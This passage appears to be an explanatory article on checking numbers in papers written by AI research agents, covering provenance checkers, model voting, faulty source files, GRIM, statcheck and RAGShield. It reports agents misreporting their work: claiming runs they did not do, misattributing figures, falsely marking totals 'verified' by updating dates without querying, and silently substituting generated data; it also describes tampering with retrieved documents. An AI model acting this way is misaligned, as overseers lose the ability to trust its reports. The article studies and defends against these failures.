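| The agent followed the method it had announced | 27% |
| The agent did the work it claims | 26% |
| The paper treats competing methods honestly | 8% |
| The paper doesn't report results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no hard-coded results | 1% |

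In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The judge rarely recorded anything that looked like cheating, though selective reporting is hard to spot if the agent didn't keep the results it left out.

These verdicts don't show where a wrong number came from, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files.

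| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Excluding the 45 numbers that weren't claims, 53 lacked support. Of these, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers in the papers are misattributed.

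The misattributed figures followed a few patterns:

| Mistake | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was competing with |
| Wrong averaging | A mean over three runs | The result of a single run |
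| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a model given raw data | 0.1437, for a model given processed data |
| Setting reported as a result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in the experiment's configuration |
| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The agent didn't necessarily invent the six numbers with no source. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

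The 81% may overstate how often agents misattribute figures, because an invented number can appear in the files by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of values in real claims and found that about 87% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the files. An annotator would therefore often find a plausible invented number in the files and could label it "wrong source".

The 1.57 seconds looks like such a coincidence. A standard deviation reported in place of a mean is much harder to explain that way, because both values describe the same kind of measurement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, but they don't give a count for each pattern. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, though its exact share is uncertain.

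### Matching a number to its source

To catch misattributed figures, a checker has to establish which file, run and computation each figure came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that attempts this without a language model, by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the words around the same number in the files.

The program first collects each number in the paper with its context. For a number in a sentence, this is the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column header and caption. The program then collects the numbers in the result files, with context such as the column header, the log line and the file name. Like Vibe-Trading, it ignores the agent's own notes and code.

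The next step is a value match that allows for rounding. If the paper gives a number *v* to *d* decimal places, a stored value *u* matches when the difference between them is at most half a unit in the last place:

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10^−*d*

For 0.8749, which has four decimal places, the limit is 0.00005. A stored value of 0.87487 is 0.00003 away, so it matches. For percentages, the program also tries 100 × *u*, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

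The program then scores how well the context of each matching entry fits the claim. If *C* is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set attached to the stored value, the score is:

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

Here |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words the two sets share, |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words across the two sets, and |*C*| is the number of words in the paper's context. Suppose the paper's context has 9 words, the entry has 10, and they share 3. Together they have 16 different words, so the score is 3/√(16 × 9), or 0.25. An entry with 94 words that shares the same 3 scores 3/√(100 × 9), or 0.10. The formula penalises long entries because they share a few words with almost any claim.

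The program keeps the best score, *S*, among the matching entries. It leaves out bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes directly from such data.

A wrong number can also get a good score if the files contain many similar values with similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, skipping 0.8749 itself. If *m* decoys score at least as high as the reported number, then:

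*p* = (1 + *m*) / 11

If none of the ten decoys does as well as the reported number, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. One decoy that does as well raises it to about 0.18. The strict settings, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose before labelling any numbers, require *p* to be at most 0.1, so the reported number has to beat all ten decoys.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | *S* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1 |
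| Unattributed | The value matches an entry, but *S* or *p* fails |
| Untraced | No entry outside the bulk data matches the value |

Two claims show how this checker differs from a value match. One paper reports that the half-chain entropy, a property of a quantum system, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two stored values match, and the better match is 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certifies the claim.

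Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result for a model that reads raw sensor data. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a check that only matches values accepts it. But the best match among the 24 is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. The annotators independently labelled the entropy as traceable and the 0.1000 as having the wrong source. The checker was right about both, though it rejected the 0.1000 by a margin of only 0.01.

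### What the checker caught

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the checker's parts on the 211 labelled claims, of which 158 were traceable and 53 were not. The table's last column shows the share of deliberately altered values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Traceable claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value match | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Value match without bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
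| The same, plus the context score | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| The same, plus the decoys (full checker) | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

The value match accepted 95% and 87% of the unsupported claims in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed separately. The full checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable.

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score. Adding the decoys removed only one more unsupported claim, but also removed 17 traceable ones. The decoys are still useful if an agent might invent numbers, because they cut the share of altered values accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

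Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same guide, passages and matching entries that the annotators used. The model recognised about 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the checker did, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were misattributed figures, so the model had the same weakness as a value match, though to a lesser degree.

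The two methods work better together. For the 129 claims that played no part in tuning any method, the published totals imply this breakdown:

| Checker | Model | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify the claims it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review. The model should probably read the certified claims too. The table shows that it rejected five of them, and none of the five was traceable, though five cases are too few to rely on.

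### Why "not certified" doesn't mean false

The checker misses most of the numbers it should certify. It found 78 of the 158 traceable claims in the labelled sample, but that sample contained extra certified claims. In whole papers, it would find only about a third of the traceable claims.

Of the 126 labelled claims that it didn't certify, 80 were traceable and 46 were not, so a reader who treated all 126 as false would reject 80 supported numbers.

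Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the traceable claims that the checker had missed. The misses fell into three groups, none related to whether the number was true. For 13 claims, the checker found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words diluted the overlap. For 6, the decoys matched as well as the right entry, which happens in dense tables of similar results. For the other 18, a different entry, often a line from a log, scored higher than the right one.

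This also makes it hard to compare agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 14,577 numbers in 99 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in a GPT-6 Astra paper, 63% in a GPT-5.6 Sol paper, and 8% to 17% in papers by the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims for Sol and about half for the other agents.

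That comparison is weak because, by design, the checker had certified about 40% of the claims labelled in each paper, which makes the agents' results look more alike. If the checker found only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Some of the gap probably exists because the two OpenAI agents label their results in a way that is easier to match.

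Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case. The AI judge found few integrity problems in its papers, and 99% of its numbers occur somewhere in its files, but the checker certified only 14%. The judge applies only two or three criteria about numbers per paper, so it may have checked a few correct headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified claims and found that some numbers were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while the agent had computed others during writing and never saved them. The researchers treat their explanation for the mismatch as a hypothesis.

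The checker reads only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, because whole numbers in these papers are mostly counts, years and labels. In the sentence "87 of 118 tasks passed (73.7%)", it would skip 87 and 118 and look for 73.7% in the results file. If that file had one row per task and no script had saved the rate, the checker would mark 73.7% as untraced, even though it is correct.

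A value match is even less useful for counts, since a number like 14 also turns up in dates, times and line numbers. Recounting the records avoids this problem.

The evidence for the checker comes from one benchmark of fifteen problems in the computational and physical sciences. The papers were in LaTeX and the results in text files, formats that suit the program. Only two members of the research team labelled claims, and one of them labelled just 48. They agreed on 45 of those 48, but only after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, 5 of the labels changed.

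The final test used 60 real claims from eight papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the checker was finished. The checker certified 29 of them and was right about 27. With so few claims, its true accuracy on certified claims could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

If the agent recorded the source of each number while writing, a checker wouldn't need to infer it later. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as a record with a link to its evidence. If an agent wrote that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 points and the log showed a smaller gain, a reviewer could list the contradicted claims and follow the link to the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that nobody has built or tested the checker the paper sketches.

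They also recommend using a script to insert values from result files, and expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they found. But an agent can still insert the wrong value, for instance by using the macro for the old method's score in a sentence about the new method.

### Recomputing a figure by vote

Another approach is to ignore the agent's saved results and compute the figure again from the source data. Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, do this to grade reports that AI models write about tables of business data. Their check has four steps:

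1. Software picks out the sentences that contain numbers.
2. A model turns each numerical claim into a question, with the claimed value as the expected answer.
3. Three other models each write a database query to answer the question, and software runs the queries on the source tables.
4. The claim counts as verified if at least two of the three models agree within 1%.

Lin and Tang adapted this procedure from *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In the original, software discards a claim if no two models agree on an answer, and otherwise compares the agreed answer with the report.

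Unlike the checker, the vote covers whole numbers and works even if no one saved the figure. It can also catch misattribution, because the models compute the quantity the sentence describes. In a manual review of 200 reports, Lin and Tang found false numbers in 38.5%, including values swapped between columns. A value match would accept a swapped value because it is still in the table, but a correct query would return a different number.

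The 1% tolerance makes sense for measurements but is too loose for large counts. For a log with 1,720 usernames, it allows a difference of 17. The models should have to agree exactly on a count.

The vote's reliability is also unclear. Lin and Tang report a correlation of 0.94 between business analysts' ratings and a score partly based on the vote. The other half of that score measures whether the report covers the main findings, so the correlation doesn't show how often the vote is wrong about a single claim.

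### When agreement is a shared mistake

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a number is right than it would be if their mistakes were independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes.

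*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly.

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so these figures probably exaggerate the risk for database queries, which can return any number. But models can still agree on a wrong number if they misunderstand the question in the same way.

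*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models on requests with two reasonable readings. One request asked for the average rental price per day of a group of films. All four models averaged the films' daily prices, but it would also be reasonable to divide the average price by the average rental period. For two films that each cost $6, one for two days and the other for six, the first method gives $2.00 a day and the second gives $1.50.

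Counts can differ much more. One question in BIRD, a standard test of database queries, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting each account once gives 55. BIRD's official answer is 2,260, because its query counts an account once for every matching row. If a report said "2,260 accounts" and two of the three models also counted every matching row, the vote would confirm the figure.

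On 17 BIRD questions, all four models agreed on an answer that BIRD marks as wrong. Asked how many banned cards have a white border, they answered 89, the number of cards, while BIRD's answer is 258, the number of rows. The models' reading is more natural here, but their agreement gave no sign that another reading existed. The models came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so mixing companies doesn't solve this problem.

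Mixing companies does help with other mistakes, such as a faulty filter. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions and tested several ways of telling correct queries from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a correct query above a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Evidence that a query is correct | Score |
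|---|---|
| It runs and returns rows | 50% |
| Several of the eight queries give the same result | 61% |
| GPT-4o judges it correct | 77% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both judge it, and software combines their scores | 82% |

The models are old, but the order of the results is still informative. Asking the same model again adds little, while adding a second judgment from another company's model improves on a judge that is already good.

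A majority vote can also help when mistakes coincide. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs, written by coding agents from the same specification, on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their mistakes were independent. Many of these shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

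The vote on Colombian law looks worse partly because it is compared with the best single model, while Ron and colleagues compare their vote with the average program. Someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best can still gain from a vote.

A more precise question can prevent a shared misreading. When a request specified one reading, the models that Xu and colleagues tested computed it correctly in 80% to 98% of cases. In *MM-ReportBench*, however, the model that writes the question receives the report and the claimed value, so its question can repeat the report's ambiguity. It is safer to take the question from the definition the agent wrote before counting, such as "count each account once, however many transactions it made".

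## What happens when the source file is wrong?

If the source file is wrong, a recount returns the wrong figure and appears to confirm it. Let *T* be the true number, *F* the number in the file and *R* the number in the report. The error in the report then has two parts:

*R* − *T* = (*R* − *F*) + (*F* − *T*)

Counting before reporting removes the first part, because it makes *R* equal to *F*, but it leaves the second part, the source error, unchanged. A recount can even make a report less accurate, though this must be rare. If a file lacks ten records and the agent overcounts by ten, correcting the count makes the figure wrong. The usual danger is that the false figure now comes with a statement that someone checked it, so the next reader has less reason to doubt it.

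A source file can be wrong in at least four ways. It may repeat an old summary, be missing records, mislabel its data, or contain data that the agent made up or simulated.

### Copied summaries

Agents at Failure-First, an AI safety research project, kept the project's totals in a copied summary called CANONICAL_METRICS.md. These included the number of test results that a language model had graded. When the project's human operator queried the database directly, the totals were very different from those in the file.

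| | Metrics file | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Graded results | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Ungraded results | 220 | 6,342 |
| Models | 146 | 144 |

The two kinds of result add up to 17,531 in the file and 17,286 in the database, a difference of 1.4%. Someone who checked only the total would have found little wrong. But going by the file, the project had graded almost 99% of these results, when the true figure was 63%.

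The error began when an agent queried the database and entered a count. Later agents updated the metrics file and a second file, AGENT_STATE.md, and added phrases such as "verified against DB". In at least one session, the agent checked the count only by comparing the two files, which agreed only because an earlier agent had filled in one from the other. This is circular verification, which means confirming a figure against a copy of itself.

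Agents also kept changing the "Last verified" date at the top of the metrics file without querying the database, so the figure looked freshly checked however old it was.

An agent that used the metrics file as its source would still have reported 17,311. But errors in copied summaries are the easiest source errors to avoid, because the original record often still exists and the agent can read it with a single query.

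Failure-First blames the workflow more than any one agent. The project's standing instructions included "If a deterministic path exists, do not explore", and querying the database for a number already in the metrics file looked like wasted work. The project proposes five safeguards:

1. An agent must query the database before it updates a "verified" figure, and the software returns a hash of the result along with the value.
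2. Each figure carries a hash of its query, the time of the query and the agent's identity.
3. The "verified" status expires after a set time or number of sessions.
4. A second agent rechecks a random sample of the verified figures.
5. A person checks any figure that will go into a paper, a grant application or a regulatory filing.

Only the last has any evidence behind it, because a person caught this error. The first looks the most useful if software runs the query and writes the date, because an agent then can't update the date without a count. Failure-First also suggests a script called `verify_metrics.py`, but agents would have to run it, and they could skip it as they skipped the query.

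The second safeguard can't reliably tell a fresh count from a copied one. Failure-First says that two entries with the same query hash would expose a redundant check, but two separate recounts would normally use the same query and so share a hash. To tell the two cases apart, the software has to record each run of the query, with its time and result.

This is one project's account of its own mistake, and the project sells services based on its research. A policy brief by Failure-First describes the findings as "directionally indicative", which is fair for a single case. The project couldn't determine which session entered the original number, so the 17,311 may have come from a faulty query or a misread column, or been invented.

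There is some independent evidence that errors become harder to catch as agents pass them on. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar put false statements into the first stage of a chain of agents. A false number became part of a calculation, then of the prose, and finally of an approved conclusion. The chance that an error escaped detection was 24.6% at one handoff and 48.3% at another.

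### Incomplete files

In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet problem made England's daily count of Covid-19 cases too low for about a week. Commercial laboratories sent their test results as CSV files to Public Health England, the agency that compiled the figures. According to *Excel*, a BBC News article of 5 October 2020, those files were sound. The agency's software then copied the results into spreadsheet templates in XLS, a format from 1987 that holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the software left off the rest.

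Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) gives the loss as 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. On 2 October, the government's dashboard showed 6,968 new cases. The newspaper Times & Star reported that the total should have included another 4,786 cases, making it 11,754. In the formula above, *R* and *F* are both 6,968, and the whole error of 4,786 is the difference between *F* and *T*. Recounting the records behind the dashboard would have given 6,968 again.

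The correction then produced another misleading figure. The totals for 3 and 4 October included the missing cases, and the figure for the 4th was 22,961. That was the number of cases added to the record that day, but far fewer were new. A note on the dashboard explained this, but a program that read only the number would have missed it.

Later research broadly confirms the size of the loss. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), who used the accident to study contact tracing, also give 15,841 cases. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, count 15,861 records and don't explain the extra 20. The BBC reported that the software cut off rows, whereas Findlater and colleagues write that whole files failed to reach the contact-tracing system. The total is too low either way, but someone looking for the fault can inspect a shortened file and can't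 inspect one that never arrived.

Contact tracers used the same records to decide whom to call, so the loss also delayed tracing. Findlater and colleagues found that tracing an affected case took six days from the test, compared with three for other cases. They found no evidence of more hospital admissions or deaths among the contacts of affected cases, though deaths were too rare for the study to detect a small difference. Infection was somewhat more common among people those contacts then met outside their households (7.9% against 5.9%).

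### Mislabelled data

A file can be complete and still give false figures if its labels are wrong. *Silent Success*, the paper about the release gate that passed without running all its checks, also examines the data in that system. The main table holds what look like sensor readings from an industrial process. One column names the source of each reading, and five of the names in it belong to measuring instruments, such as `temp_probe_1`. (Jeon replaced the real names to keep the system anonymous.)

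Programs, not instruments, generated all 124,432 rows of the table. Jeon established this by accounting for every row instead of taking a sample. The table divides into blocks of 3,066, 120,960, 270 and 136 rows. The size of each block matches a separate prediction, and no rows are left over.

Suppose an agent had to report how many readings `temp_probe_1` took. It would count the rows with that label correctly, but its answer would be wrong because the probe took no readings. Nothing else in the rows would reveal the error. Another column rates the confidence of each reading, but the rating depends entirely on the source name, and it is "high" for the simulator as well as for four of the five instruments. Every row would also pass a format check, because a generated temperature has the same form as a measured one.

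Jeon took these measurements on a development system with a simulator attached, where generated data is normal. The fault is in the labels, which don't show that the data was generated.

The system's circular verification involved data as well as documents. When a person approves a fix to the industrial process, one program writes a curve of invented readings into the table. Jeon found 270 such rows under an instrument's name. A second program then reads the table to check whether the fix worked. In the case Jeon examined, it reported success based on 24 values, all of which the system had written itself.

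Outsiders can repeat the counts using the data snapshot Jeon has published, but they can't inspect the system to check that the snapshot is a faithful copy. The figures also describe only one machine at one moment, so they don't show how common such labels are.

### Data made by the agent

An agent can also create the source file's contents itself, often because it has run into an ordinary obstacle. Suppose it writes this program to test a method on medical records:

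```python
try:
    visits = load_dataset("clinic_visits")
except Exception:
    visits = make_random_visits(5000)   # so the rest can run

accuracy = train_and_test(visits)
with open("results.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"records": len(visits), "accuracy": accuracy}, f)
```

If the dataset doesn't load, the program generates 5,000 fake visits, tests the method on them and saves the accuracy in `results.json`. A report that gives this accuracy "on 5,000 clinic visits" will pass every check described so far. A recount returns 5,000, and a value match finds the accuracy in the file. A stricter checker confirms that the accuracy belongs to the right metric and run, and a receipt shows that the program really ran. A rule against citing files that the model typed doesn't help either, because the program wrote this one.

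The agent could also type `accuracy = 0.81` into the program and save that. The file would look the same.

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, estimated how often research agents rely on generated data. They compared their own system, YouRA, with AI Scientist V2 and with MLR-Agent, the agent that comes with MLR-Bench. Each system wrote papers on ten tasks with each of three Claude models, which made 90 papers in all. Two AI analysers, one running a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI, then read each paper and its experiment folder and chose one of three labels:

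- **Real:** the experiments ran on real datasets.
- **Synthetic:** the experiments ran on artificially generated data.
- **Fabricated:** the paper reports values with no runnable experiment behind them.

The table shows how many papers both analysers labelled Real, out of ten for each model.

| System | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouRA | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 of 30 |
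| AI Scientist V2 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 of 30 |
| MLR-Agent | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 of 30 |

Among the other papers, only one case was labeled Fabricated, and the rest were labeled Synthetic. *Into the Unknown* likewise found that agents rarely typed results into their programs. More commonly, an agent actually runs the program but on generated data, which is harder to notice because the code, logs and results all agree.

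The analysers gave the same label to 85 of the 90 papers. Using either one alone hardly changes the totals (27 or 28 for YouRA, 18 for AI Scientist V2 and 12 for MLR-Agent) and doesn't change the ranking. Both analysers could still be wrong where they agree, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and Woo and colleagues don't report any human check of these labels.

They did have people check a different set of automated judgments, which flagged problems such as faked results and nonexistent citations in the same systems' papers. The reviewers confirmed 203 of 270 flags, or 75.2%. That rate doesn't apply to the data labels. Telling real data from generated data may well be easier, because the code usually shows which dataset it loads.

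YouRA also had advantages in the comparison. Its developers ran it and used each system as released, so YouRA had research tools that MLR-Agent lacked. YouRA also has a built-in detector for mock data and typed-in results, and it sends the work back for repair when it finds them, which may explain much of its lead. With only ten tasks per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance. AI Scientist V2 produced eight real-data papers with one model and three with another.

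A Synthetic label doesn't mean a paper is misleading. Simulated data suits many research questions, and the labels don't record whether the paper disclosed it. So MLR-Agent's result of 11 out of 30 doesn't mean its other 19 papers misled anyone. In the clinic example, the report would have been accurate if it had said "5,000 simulated visits".

### Does a recount at least locate the fault?

Checking figures against the source file narrows the search for an error, even when the file itself is wrong. If a figure is false but matches the file, the fault lies in the file or in whatever produced it, and a report that names the file and the query shows the reader where to start. How much this helps depends on which other records have survived.

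Correcting a wrong source file works well when an earlier record exists. In 2020, the laboratories still had intact files, so Public Health England could recover the missing cases. It discovered the problem overnight on 2 October and had sent all the outstanding cases to the contact tracers by 1am on 3 October. Failure-First could also correct its totals from the database, but it could trace the false total only part of the way back. The project's version history preserved the early number but didn't show for certain which session had produced it.

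Some records have no traceable origin. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026), a companion to *Silent Success*, traced 194,620 rows in two of the system's tables to the code that produced them. For 3,070 rows, the project contained data files but no code that could have made them. A recount can lead a reader to those rows but can't show where they came from.

People can also mistake data without this kind of label for good data. Jeon points out that an international standard for statistical data has no code for a value of unknown origin and lets users assume that a value without a status code is normal. Under that convention, the 3,070 rows would count as ordinary, trusted data. It would be safer to mark them "origin unknown".

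Knowing where a value came from helps only if someone acts on it. Jeon first labelled each row as raw, derived or interpolated, which covered 36.1% of the rows. Adding a fourth label, for values drawn at random around a reference, raised this to 98.4%. The system's two verification programs still reported success. Together they read only 32 rows, none of which had the new label. The original labels already showed that all 32 were generated, but neither program checked the labels.

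The result changed only when Jeon restricted the programs to observed data. Both verdicts then went from "pass" to "undetermined". Jeon doesn't count this as a success for labelling, because neither program received better evidence. It is still an improvement for a report, because "undetermined" was true and "pass" was unsupported.

Labels of origin don't fix a query that reads the wrong rows. One of the two programs had to check 45 new rows but instead reported on the eight with the latest timestamps. Those eight were dated about 14 months in the future, and none was among the 45.

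Detecting data that an agent generated depends on whether the agent kept its code. Woo and colleagues' analysers could tell real data from generated data because they had the whole experiment folder. A reader who has only `results.json` sees 5,000 records and an accuracy, with no sign that the dataset failed to load. The program could record this by saving one more field, such as `"data": "random"`, whenever it falls back on made-up visits.

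## How can a wrong source file be detected?

To detect an error in a source file, an agent or a person needs evidence that the same fault couldn't have affected. In the Covid-19 case, the laboratories' original files could provide that evidence. Failure-First's two summary files couldn't be used to check each other because one was a copy of the other.

There are six main ways to get such evidence, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

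| Method | Can find | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency tests | Summary figures that contradict each other | Missing records, wrong labels, generated data |
| Totals from another system | Missing and duplicated records | Wrong labels, generated data |
| Registry of known values | Altered or outdated copies of a published figure | Errors in new results |
| Telling an agent to look for problems | Gaps, mixed units, sources that disagree | Faults that leave no trace in the data |
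| Running the work again | Figures changed by hand, missing or broken files | Flaws in the code or data |
| Checking raw records by hand | Records that don't match what happened | Rare errors outside the sample |

### Figures that can't all be true

The easiest test needs only the figures in the file. Suppose a file gives 3.47 as the average of 20 whole-number answers. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of 20 whole-number answers averages 3.47, so either the average or the number of answers is wrong.

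This is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. An average *M*, given to *d* decimal places for *n* whole-number answers, is possible only if some whole number *k* satisfies:

|*k*/*n* − *M*| ≤ ½ × 10^−*d*

The test also works for percentages. The CSV example produced five pass rates, and only 73.7% is a possible share of 118 tasks. A pass rate of 75.0% must have used a different total, because 88 of 118 tasks is 74.6% and 89 is 75.4%.

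GRIM gets weaker as the number of answers grows. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a random error has about an 80% chance of producing an impossible average. With 100 answers or more, every ending is possible and the test can't detect any errors.

Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test, according to *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019). But an impossible average doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of animal studies, applied GRIM to 11 studies and found possible inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out those seven made no material difference to the combined results.

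Machine learning scores also constrain each other. Suppose a test set has 40 sick patients and 60 healthy ones, and a model correctly identifies 90% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. It then gets 36 + 48 = 84 out of 100 right, so a file that lists these rates with an accuracy of 88% must contain an error. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this idea into numerical tests, and the software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) offers 17 of them for different kinds of experiment. The package reports an inconsistency only if no set of right and wrong answers could produce the scores.

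A program called statcheck does the same for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology articles normally print each p-value next to the two or three numbers needed to calculate it. Statcheck converts the article to plain text, finds results in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

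In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and were able to extract results from 16,695 of them.

| | Inconsistent | Inconsistent in a way that changes significance |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one such p-value | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| All 258,105 p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The serious errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Researchers may be less careful in checking results they hoped for, but Nuijten and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

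Statcheck read only 67.5% of the results in 49 articles that people had also checked by hand. It mostly missed results in tables and results with an extra figure in the middle. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts its overall accuracy in flagging inconsistencies at 96.2% to 99.9%.

Statcheck can't identify which number is wrong. If an author types a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck will flag the p-value even though the p-value is correct. Finding the wrong number usually requires the raw data.

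Two psychology journals later adopted statcheck in peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from these journals and two similar ones, and reports that inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that used statcheck. The journals weren't assigned at random, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

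Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that GRIM and statcheck test only whether figures agree with each other, not whether an experiment produced them. The clinic program's 5,000 invented visits would pass. A file that has lost a third of its records can also pass, because the average of the remaining records is still a possible average.

### Totals from another system

Detecting missing records requires a figure from outside the file, such as a control total. The sending system calculates this total from its own records and sends it along with them. The receiving system repeats the calculation on the records it received and compares the two totals.

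Public Health England's software could have compared the number of Covid-19 cases in each laboratory's file with the number in the spreadsheet template. If a laboratory had sent 2,000 cases and the template held about 1,400, the software would have detected the mismatch immediately.

As with the CSV file, duplicates can offset missing records in a count. Here, the software has lost invoice 103 and copied invoice 102 twice:

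| | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice numbers | 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 | 101, 102, 102, 104, 105 |
| Amounts | £40, £60, £60, £90, £50 | £40, £60, £60, £90, £50 |
| Number of records | 5 | 5 |
| Total amount | £300 | £300 |
| Sum of invoice numbers | 515 | 514 |

The record counts match, and so do the amounts, because both invoices are for £60. The fault shows up only in the sum of the invoice numbers. That sum has no meaning of its own, but it is easy to calculate and changes when one invoice replaces another.

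The sending system has to calculate the total before the point where records could go missing. The totals can still differ when no records are missing, for example if one system counted at midnight and the other at nine in the morning. The total therefore needs a time and a definition, like any other figure.

Control totals don't detect wrong labels or generated data. In the system that Jeon studied, the simulator's count of its rows would have matched the table even though the instrument names were false.

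### Registries of known values

Some figures, such as a tax allowance, have an official value that many documents repeat. Software can collect these values in a registry and check each new document against it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this to government question-answering systems, which retrieve passages from official documents and give them to a language model. It guards against an insider who changes a single figure in one of those documents.

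Existing defences mostly compare passages by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. In Patil's tests, changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 barely changed the passage's embedding because the topic stayed the same. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1, so a filter that looks for unusual passages had almost nothing to detect.

RAGShield compares the figures themselves:

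1. It extracts each dollar amount or percentage, together with what the figure measures and whom it applies to.
2. It looks up the same item in the registry, ignoring entries from the document it is checking.
3. It flags the figure if the other sources contradict it.
4. It compares the date of any change with a calendar of official updates. The US tax agency, the IRS, announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in April is suspicious.

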